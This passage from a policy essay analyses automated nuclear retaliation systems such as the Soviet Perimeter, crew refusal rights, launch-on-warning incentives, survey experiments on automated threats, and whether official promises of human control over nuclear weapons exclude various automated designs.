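A second crew is most useful if it has different information from the first. The well-informed crew in the table refuses 80 per cent of false alarms (*a*) and 10 per cent of real ones (*b*). If a second crew is just as good, its errors are independent, and both crews must agree before a launch, together they refuse 96 per cent of false alarms and 19 per cent of real ones. The system's 100 alarms would then lead to about 2 false launches and 32 retaliations, instead of 12 and 36 with one crew. Two crews reading copies of the same console would make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be much smaller. Either crew could also defer to the other, as participants deferred to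 a trained analyst in the aircraft experiment.

Finally, the officers need permission to refuse. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes the limited independence of subordinates as a safety valve. Officers can question an order that does not fit what they see, carry it out slowly or refuse it as plainly unlawful, so a bad order does not automatically spread through the whole force. Machines that obey perfectly would remove this protection.

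Torges distinguishes safeguards that ensure an order is genuine from those that check whether it is sound. Commanders have good reason to adopt the first kind because it protects their control. They often resist the second kind because it limits what they can do, and adopting it usually requires their agreement. This would explain why American missile crews check that an order is authentic but not that the attack is real.

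Torges mentions narrow grounds for refusal, such as legality. Retaliation against a real attack might be lawful, and a bunker crew would be doubting whether the attack had happened. The crew would therefore need explicit permission to refuse when a warning looks false, and would need to believe that they would not be punished for refusing. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for failing to keep a proper log. He received no reward, and he later said that giving him one would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system.

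### The objection that refusal weakens deterrence

An enemy may be less afraid of a system whose crew might not launch. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* recalls the film *WarGames* (1983), in which the American military replaces its silo officers with a computer because they did not turn their keys in a simulated attack. The computer then nearly starts a world war because it cannot tell a game from reality.

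The objection is correct that *b* lowers the chance of retaliation. If the rest of the system works 90 per cent of the time and the crew refuses 10 per cent of real alarms, that chance falls from 90 to 81 per cent. Few leaders would attack a nuclear power at those odds. If the crew refused half of all real alarms, the chance would be 45 per cent, and an enemy who knew this might be tempted. But an enemy would struggle to find this out, because the state itself could not measure *b* reliably in exercises.

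The objection applies to crews that refuse from conscience or confusion, but not to better information, which can raise *a* and lower *b* together. A state could prevent such refusals by choosing officers who always obey, but it would also lose the useful refusals. In the example of 100 alarms, replacing the well-informed crew with one that always launches would add 4 retaliations and 48 false launches.

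## How do these designs affect deterrence and crises?

The chance of retaliation matters to a state's own leaders as well as to its enemies. Leaders who think an enemy first strike would leave them unable to retaliate have a reason to launch on a warning, before they know whether it is true. The main argument for partial automation is that a back-up they trust removes this reason, so they can wait to find out whether the attack is real.

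### A system to restrain its owners

The fullest version of the argument comes from two former Soviet insiders, Valery Yarynich and the space official Alexander Zheleznyakov, interviewed in Thompson (2009), *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. After the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners assumed they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar detection and the first impact. Yarynich said the purpose of Perimeter was "to avoid a tragic mistake". By his account, leaders who saw an ambiguous signal could switch the system on and wait. It would stand down if the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, but the bunker crew could still retaliate if it was an attack.

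Zheleznyakov focused more on the people around the leader. He said Perimeter was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", because revenge would follow an attack whatever happened. Barrett similarly suggests that the system's most important audience may have been Soviet generals, who might otherwise have pressed for a pre-emptive attack or launch on warning.

Blair also thought the Dead Hand could be less dangerous than launch on warning. In Barrett's summary, this benefit depends on whether leaders have activated the system and are confident that it works.

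### How much pressure does a back-up remove?

A simple calculation shows when the argument is strong. Suppose leaders think a false launch and a failed retaliation are equally bad, and that launching early would certainly succeed. Let *w* be the chance that an alarm is real, and *s* the chance that their forces would still retaliate if they waited and the attack was real. Launching early prevents a failed retaliation only if the attack is real and waiting would have failed. It therefore makes sense only when:

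- w × (1 − s) > 1 − w, which is the same as w > 1 ÷ (2 − s)

To retaliate after waiting, the state needs both an order that gets through and enough missiles to carry it out. With invented numbers, and treating the two as independent:

| Chance that an order gets through | Chance that enough missiles survive | Chance of retaliation after waiting (*s*) | How sure leaders must be to launch early |
|---|---|---|---|
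| 50% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 57% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 65% |

If a country's missiles are safe from attack, a back-up like Perimeter makes its leaders much more willing to wait before ordering a launch, but it makes little difference if the missiles are vulnerable.

Many writers on Russia think its missiles are vulnerable. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig 2006) argues that cutting the forces on high alert to about 500 warheads on each side would not reduce the risk of accidental launch, because Russian forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike. A back-up channel for orders does not reduce that vulnerability either. An analysis published by IEER, an American research institute, describes simulations in which Russian leaders had to decide on retaliation within three or four minutes to avoid losing their weapons.

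Soviet planners may have had less reason to hurry, because they did not need many of their missiles to survive an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet document suggesting that the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive. Those launchers could still have destroyed 80 targets in the United States. If that was enough, the Soviet Union was closer to the second row of the table than to the fourth.

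The calculation also depends on what leaders believe. If a back-up works 90 per cent of the time but leaders think it works only half the time, they will feel as much pressure as if they were right. Nobody can test such a system in a real nuclear attack, so a cautious leader has good reason to doubt it.

The leaders must also arm the system in time. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, activating reserve command centres may be one of the steps that follow a high alert. If leaders armed Perimeter ten minutes before impact, part of the back-up might therefore not be ready.

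Finally, leaders must actually wait. Arming a back-up does not prevent them from launching on warning a minute later, and Podvig writes that the Soviet command system technically allowed such a launch.

### Did Soviet leaders become more patient?

No public evidence shows that Perimeter changed how Soviet leaders behaved. When engineers began work on the command rocket in 1974, the Soviet Union had already chosen to absorb an attack before retaliating. Perimeter may have helped leaders keep to that policy, but it cannot have been the original reason for it.

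Known false alarms do not show a change either. On 13 January 1978, during a party official's visit to a radar site in the Soviet Far East, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The computer reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the warning system treated the track of an American missile used for calibration as real. Podvig notes that neither event activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch. The 1983 alarm did not lead to a launch either, and all three happened before Perimeter reportedly entered service in January 1985.

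The best-known alarm after that date came in January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear terminal to speak to the military leadership. Podvig doubts this, and no account of the incident suggests that Yeltsin issued the preliminary command. Podvig's review of known alarms also includes no case of leaders switching on Perimeter and waiting, the response Yarynich described. Leaders seem to have been restrained both before and after the system was introduced, though these few alarms can't rule out an effect on their private thinking.

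In the early 1980s, as Perimeter was nearing service, Soviet planners also wanted to be able to retaliate faster, while an attack was still under way but only after the first explosions. Engineers hardened the missiles and other equipment so that a missile could launch even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. This expensive programme suggests that planners did not think a back-up system for sending launch orders was enough.

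The pressure to launch early did not disappear after Perimeter entered service. Thirty years later, Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, still urged the Russian and American presidents to abandon launch on warning and stop practising it. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it had reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies. A 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that these statements may be meant to keep an attacker guessing and do not show that Russia prefers to launch on warning. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a working back-up has made early launch unnecessary.

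### Automation as a threat

Leaders who no longer fear decapitation might become bolder instead of calmer. Automation could also help a state threaten others, because a threat is more believable when the leader has given up the power to back out of it. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) tested this idea in three preregistered survey experiments in Britain.

Participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030. The war in Ukraine had formally ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin was still in power. Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

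In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision about launching. In the automated version, Russian AI systems would launch a weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

The three studies differed as follows:

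| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 Members of Parliament |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Wording | Stated whether Putin or a computer had the final say | Left this sentence out | Left this sentence out |
| Comparison | Each person read one of the two threats | Each person read one of the two threats | Each MP read both, in random order |
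| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% for both |
| Support for using missiles or aircraft anyway | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

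In Study 1, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it, perhaps because Britain has a treaty obligation to defend Estonia. Automation did not significantly change how threatening participants thought Russia was, or their support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz think this may be because any explicit nuclear threat was enough to bring these opinions close to their limits.

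Their theory is that automation makes people back down by making a threat more believable. Only Study 1, which had the strongest wording, found both effects together. In Study 2, the public found the automated threat more believable but was not significantly more willing to give in. The MPs were more willing to give in but did not find the threat more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers, neither of which the experiment tested. The MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so chosen the safer option. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was unprecedented.

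The result for MPs may also be partly luck. Nine per cent of 117 is only 10 or 11 people. The reported p-value is about 0.02, which means that if automation made no difference, a result at least this extreme would occur about once in 50 studies. But the MPs answered three main questions, and if their answers were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 6 per cent.

Making a threat explicit seems to raise MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use more than automating it does. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also tested a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. After that warning, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent on average. An explicit threat under Putin's control raised this to 38.5 per cent, and automation raised it only to 39.1 per cent.

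These experiments provide little evidence about the designs covered here, because they tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first if NATO intervened in Estonia, not retaliation after decapitation. The main doubt about the Estonia threat is whether Putin would be willing to start a nuclear war, whereas after decapitation it is whether anyone could still retaliate. Automation could remove either doubt, but the experiments bear mainly on the first.

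The experiments also compared a human decision with a fully automatic one. No participant read about a veto, a duty crew or a rule that required nuclear explosions before launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that others test different degrees of automation, and they leave the question of deterring decapitation to future research.

### Why keep a deterrent secret?

A system cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. Yet the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret even from Yuli Kvitsinsky, its lead arms negotiator when the system was created. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it.

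This secrecy fits Yarynich and Zheleznyakov's explanation, since only Soviet leaders and generals needed to know about a system meant to restrain them. But it could also have had other causes. Thompson reports that the Soviet military feared the United States would find a way to disable the system, and Soviet officials were secretive about most military matters anyway.

Secrecy had a serious drawback even if the system did calm Soviet leaders. If American planners had believed that killing the leadership would prevent retaliation, they might have been more willing to try it. Perimeter would then have helped to destroy both countries without having deterred the attack. Belyakov's proposal to announce the automatic mode would have addressed this problem, but by making the system more dangerous.

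The United States, by contrast, told the Soviet Union about its airborne command post, Looking Glass. From 1961 to 1990 it kept aircraft in the air that could order a launch if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. By 2009 Yarynich wanted Russia to be similarly open about Perimeter. He thought the system could still restrain Russia's own leaders, but could also deter enemies if they knew about it. Lowther and McGiffin, who have argued for an American Dead Hand, also want it to deter attacks, so it would have to be public.

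### What could an adversary check?

A state that wants to deter an attack needs its enemy to believe that retaliation will follow. To reassure the same enemy about accidents, it must also show that people or sensors can prevent a false launch. Proving this is harder than announcing that the system exists, because outsiders can usually see only the equipment, while the safeguards depend largely on software, orders and training.

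| Design | What an outsider might see | What the state could change unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Relay of orders | Aircraft, rocket bases and test flights | Who or what can start the transmission |
| Relay of authority | A bunker and its staff | Whether the crew may refuse, or is needed at all |
| Detonation confirmation | Some of the sensors | Whether a launch depends on them |
| Voting rule (k-of-n) | Some of the sensors | How many must agree |
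| Arming order | Perhaps a wider alert at the same time | Whether the system is dormant or armed |
| Default launch with veto | Very little | Whether silence means launch |

A system that relays launch orders is the easiest design to demonstrate, because a state can fly the aircraft or test the rocket in public. The state would still have to explain what it was demonstrating, because observers can miss the significance of a test, as American intelligence did with the November 1984 exercise. The purchases for the Urals bunker similarly did not reveal whether its crew could refuse to launch.

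Voting rules and vetoes would be the easiest safeguards to weaken quietly. A technician could change a three-of-five rule to one-of-five by editing a number, and could reverse whether silence counts as approval with a similar edit. A duty crew is only a little harder to remove if its console already sends an electronic signal, since software could send the same signal. If Khalin is right about Perimeter's automatic mode, Russia may not need to build anything new to remove the crew.

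A state would find it harder to secretly remove missile crews from the launch sequence if each launch required people to turn keys at separate sites and the missiles could not receive remote launch commands. To automate that final step, the state would have to refit hundreds of missiles, and an adversary might notice the work. But without remote launch, the state would also lack its best means of retaliating if it lost its crews.

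Inspections could help, though they would confirm only what inspectors saw on the day of the visit. They could also reveal a bunker's location or a weakness in its communications, which an opponent might realistically exploit. Schwartz and Horowitz describe crisis war games with officers, officials and academics from around the world, in which many players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command system chose to do so.

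Without inspections, a state has to rely on others believing what it says about its system. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union never tried to explain to the United States that its procedures emphasised waiting, and might not have succeeded if it had. Its 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism. American officials read the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability. A statement about a veto or a sensor rule would have been even harder for them to check.

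## Which designs do current promises of human control allow?

Several governments have publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but none of the main promises mentions a veto, a sensor rule or a duty crew. They use general phrases such as "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points out that states have no agreed definitions for such phrases. Whether a design keeps a promise therefore depends on how one interprets them.

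### What governments have promised

Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech by the association's executive director, quotes the main commitments:

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
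| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| 2024 | US defence authorization law | The use of AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | Urges nuclear states to adopt policies under which systems that use AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" |
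| 2026 | US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for "informing and executing the President's decisions" |
| May 2026 | Russian report to the same conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |

In 2023, the US State Department's first draft of a declaration on military AI repeated the 2022 language, but the published version left it out. The 2026 report restored most of it, but only for the United States.

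China has accepted less than the three Western states. It agreed with Biden on human control over the decision itself, but not over the steps that inform the decision or carry it out. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step and add that much work remains. Russia called its own practice an "immutable constant", but Kimball's list includes no joint agreement between Russia and another nuclear power.

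No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution in the table, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. Three of the opponents had made a similar promise of human control in 2022, so the votes don't show that all nine states want machines to decide. Some may have disliked that the resolution also urges governments to publish their policies and doctrines.

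The May 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association reported in November that the nuclear-weapon states were consulting one another. That month, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observed that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches on its own, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing one.

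### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea, by contrast, provides for automatic retaliation, at least in law. Under a law of September 2022, if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The same law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear use.

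Analysts disagree about who or what would launch. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, the South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu argues that the clause describes an automatic system like Perimeter, and that reading it as delegation may go too far. The American analyst Ankit Panda, quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, thought it might mean that a senior official would authorise the strike if Kim were killed. Panda's reading seems more likely for now, because Lee expects North Korea to build such a system only in the long term and describes North Korea's early warning as weak. "Automatically" may mean only that officers need no fresh permission.

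Regardless of who launches, the trigger in North Korea's law is much looser than the conditions reported for Perimeter. The attack does not have to be nuclear, and the command system only has to be in danger, not destroyed or out of contact. South Korea has plans for precision strikes on the North's leadership and missile launchers. Under the law's wording, such a conventional strike could bring nuclear retaliation while Kim was still alive and able to give orders.

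The South Korean government released North Korea's revised constitution in May 2026. Article 89, as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation. The article does not provide for an automatic strike. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution* reported that the constitution requires one, but the provision it quoted closely matches the 2022 law.

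The institute calls this North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it probably publicises existing plans, and that the 2022 law already provided for delegation. They disagree because a clause in that law is ambiguous. Neither analysis mentions a repeal of the clause, so it may still apply alongside Article 89. If so, North Korean law now provides both for passing authority to someone else, which keeps a person in the decision, and for a strike that may not need a person to decide.

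### Does an order given on Monday control a launch on Thursday?

Suppose a country's leaders expect war and arm an automatic system on Monday. On Thursday an attack kills them, sensors register nuclear explosions, and the missiles launch without further human action. Perimeter's automatic mode would work this way, if Khodorkovsky has understood Khalin correctly.

The Biden–Xi phrase, "human control over the decision", is the easiest to satisfy. A government could argue that its leaders made the decision in advance, when they set the conditions for launch, and that the machine only checked whether those conditions were met. A critic would answer that the leaders decided about an attack they had imagined, while the later explosions might come from terrorists or a third country. The two presidents did not say when the decision must be made, so the phrase supports either reading.

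Russia's wording is no stricter. If arming the system counts as playing a "decisive role", Russia could use the automatic mode without breaking its promise. The report also contains a promise of strict oversight by the highest military and political leadership, but leaders who have switched the system on could claim to have exercised it.

The American law is harder to get around because it covers the execution of a president's decision as well as the decision itself. An officer who turned a key on Thursday would clearly be taking a positive action. A lawyer might claim that the officers who armed the system on Monday had already executed the decision, but that is a strained reading of "executed", since arming the system does not launch any missiles.

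Requiring a human "in the loop" for "executing" the decision excludes the Monday system most clearly, because nobody acts on Thursday. The 2022 paper probably excludes it too, because launching is plainly an action critical to executing a decision.

Under the UN resolution, the argument would depend on the meaning of "initiate". The leaders could say they initiated the decision and the machine finished it. But the resolution also urges that such systems remain "subject to human control and oversight", and nobody can oversee the system once everyone with access to it is dead or cut off.

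### Testing the other designs

The table applies the three phrases that differ most. These are readings of short texts, and a government's lawyers might reach different ones.

| Design | "Human control over the decision" | "Positive human actions in execution" | Human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming order, then automatic launch | Arguable | Probably not | No |
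| Default launch with veto | Arguable while leaders can still stop it | No | No |
| Detonation confirmation or voting rule, then automatic launch | Only if leaders armed it | Probably not | No |
| Detonation confirmation or voting rule, then crews launch on a leader's conditional order | Yes | Yes | Yes for executing, doubtful for informing |
| Order relayed to crews | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authority relayed to a duty crew | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
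| Order sent straight to missiles | Yes | Yes, if a person starts the transmission | Yes, if a person starts the transmission |

The word "positive" matters most for the veto, because an officer who lets a countdown run out has taken no action and so has not met the requirement in American law. A veto comes closer to satisfying the Biden–Xi phrase, but only while leaders can still be reached. The design is meant for situations in which they are cut off, and they would then have no control over the decision.

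Detonation confirmation and voting are rules about evidence, so on their own they neither keep nor break a promise about who launches. Phillips and Starr proposed a procedure in which the president gives a conditional order and crews turn their keys once detectors report an explosion. This procedure passes both tests of execution, but it is harder to reconcile with the word "informing" in the American promise of 2026. The detectors would signal the silos directly, with no officer in between to judge the report, and the promise, taken literally, requires a person at that point as well. Few discussions of human control examine this word, although it covers the stage at which automation worries Podvig most.

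The duty crew raises a different problem because the American texts refer to decisions by the president. If the president is dead and three officers in a bunker decide to launch, they are carrying out a presidential decision only if an earlier delegation counts as one. The 2022 paper avoids this problem by referring to "sovereign decisions", though that wording may reflect the three countries' different constitutions rather than concern about decapitation.

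Direct firing passes every test because one person at a transmitter is enough, even though nobody at the missiles can refuse. A crew ordered to turn a key whenever a red light comes on would also pass every test that a crew free to decide passes. The phrases require a human at some of the five moments for judgment, but none requires that person to have information beyond what the machine provides or permission to refuse.

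Some of the promises are also limited to AI. The American law protects human action against the integration of AI, and the UN resolution applies to command systems "that integrate artificial intelligence". The Monday system could run on a counter and a timer, which many engineers wouldn't call AI, so these promises may not cover it. The 2022 paper and the Biden–Xi understanding aren't limited to AI, which makes them more useful here in that respect than the newer texts.

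### Making the promise concrete

The Arms Control Association's magazine ran two features on the problem in November 2026. The first seeks safeguards through cooperative security agreements. The second, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, covers the same subject as *Firebreaks*, a European Leadership Network research project. *Firebreaks* describes earlier recommendations in this field as "tentative and scattershot", partly because nuclear operations are so opaque.

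Kimball uses "firebreak" to mean an automated barrier that blocks any step towards nuclear use unless a human approves it. Kimball wants to keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and to ban the use of AI to select nuclear targets during a war. Physical separation is the more useful of the two proposals for limiting automated retaliation. It would rule out missiles that fire on an AI system's signal, whatever leaders had ordered beforehand. Governments would have to extend it to every automatic connection to cover simple light and pressure sensors wired to a command rocket.

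Requiring human approval also leaves open when a person must approve. A promise could settle this by requiring a person to act after evidence of the particular attack arrives, and by making launch impossible otherwise. That would exclude the Monday system and default launch with veto, but allow relays to crews and the procedure Phillips and Starr proposed. A state that expects to lose both its leaders and its crews would object, because the rule forbids the only designs that could still retaliate. The rule would also need to include a right to refuse, because without one it would do nothing for a crew that has to obey a red light.

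The American promise of 2026 also requires a human in the loop for decisions to "terminate" nuclear use. The drafters presumably wanted to prevent a machine from ending a war without human approval. But the requirement might also prohibit a safeguard that automatically halts a mistaken strike after it has begun. A rule written to prevent false launches would require a person to start a strike but not to stop one, although automatic stopping makes failed retaliation more likely.

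The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Its author, Isabelle Williams, wants the reviews to cover AI in intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support as well as in the command system. She argues that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on assessments written by AI or must use AI to keep up with events. Reviewers may also have to drop some old assumptions, such as that systems behave largely as intended and that engineers can test them adequately.

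A review could cover details that a diplomatic text is unlikely to include, such as how the system's voting logic treats a failed sensor, how long an arming order lasts, and whether a crew may refuse an order. A government can order a review without waiting for its rivals. Reviewers might also decide that some functions should be removed. The same organisation's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls AI for automated retaliatory launch "highly risky" and advises against it.

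Reviewers would still have to judge how the system would behave in a war that nobody has fought. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

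### Objections from verification and secrecy

Critics can reasonably question promises of human control that nobody can verify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's weapons. Outsiders would struggle to tell a system that waits for a person's decision at the time of launch from one that needs only an order given days earlier.

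Kimball's September 2026 editorial proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. If only the audited state can read an audit, it may make that state's system safer but won't reassure anyone else. Sharing the audit with rivals may reveal the system's weaknesses to them. Reports could stay general enough to avoid this, but they might then add little to the existing promises.

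Perry World House is more hopeful, arguing that people overstate two obstacles to an agreement, the speed of AI progress and the role of private companies. Militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would not go out of date at once. Commercial AI also comes with partly public standards and testing practices, which governments could refer to in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes. The argument about speed applies well to automated retaliation, since Soviet engineers designed an automatic mode decades ago. Public standards would help much less, because no company publishes tests of the rule that connects a nuclear detector to a command rocket, and governments would want to keep that rule secret.

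Some governments may also prefer to leave enemies unsure whether retaliation requires a human decision. If a state promises to launch its missiles only if a person acts after an attack, an enemy may conclude that it could prevent retaliation by killing enough of the people who could order it. The Institute for the Study of War suggests that North Korea publicised its delegation plans to counter this belief. A state can reduce the problem by promising that a person will decide but keeping secret how many people could do so and where they are.

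An unverifiable promise can still constrain the government that made it. An officer or engineer who objects to an automatic mode can cite the promise, and leaders who drop it may have to explain why. The American law is stronger in this respect than a summit statement, because members of Congress can question officials about a new system in closed session and learn details that no foreign inspector would see.
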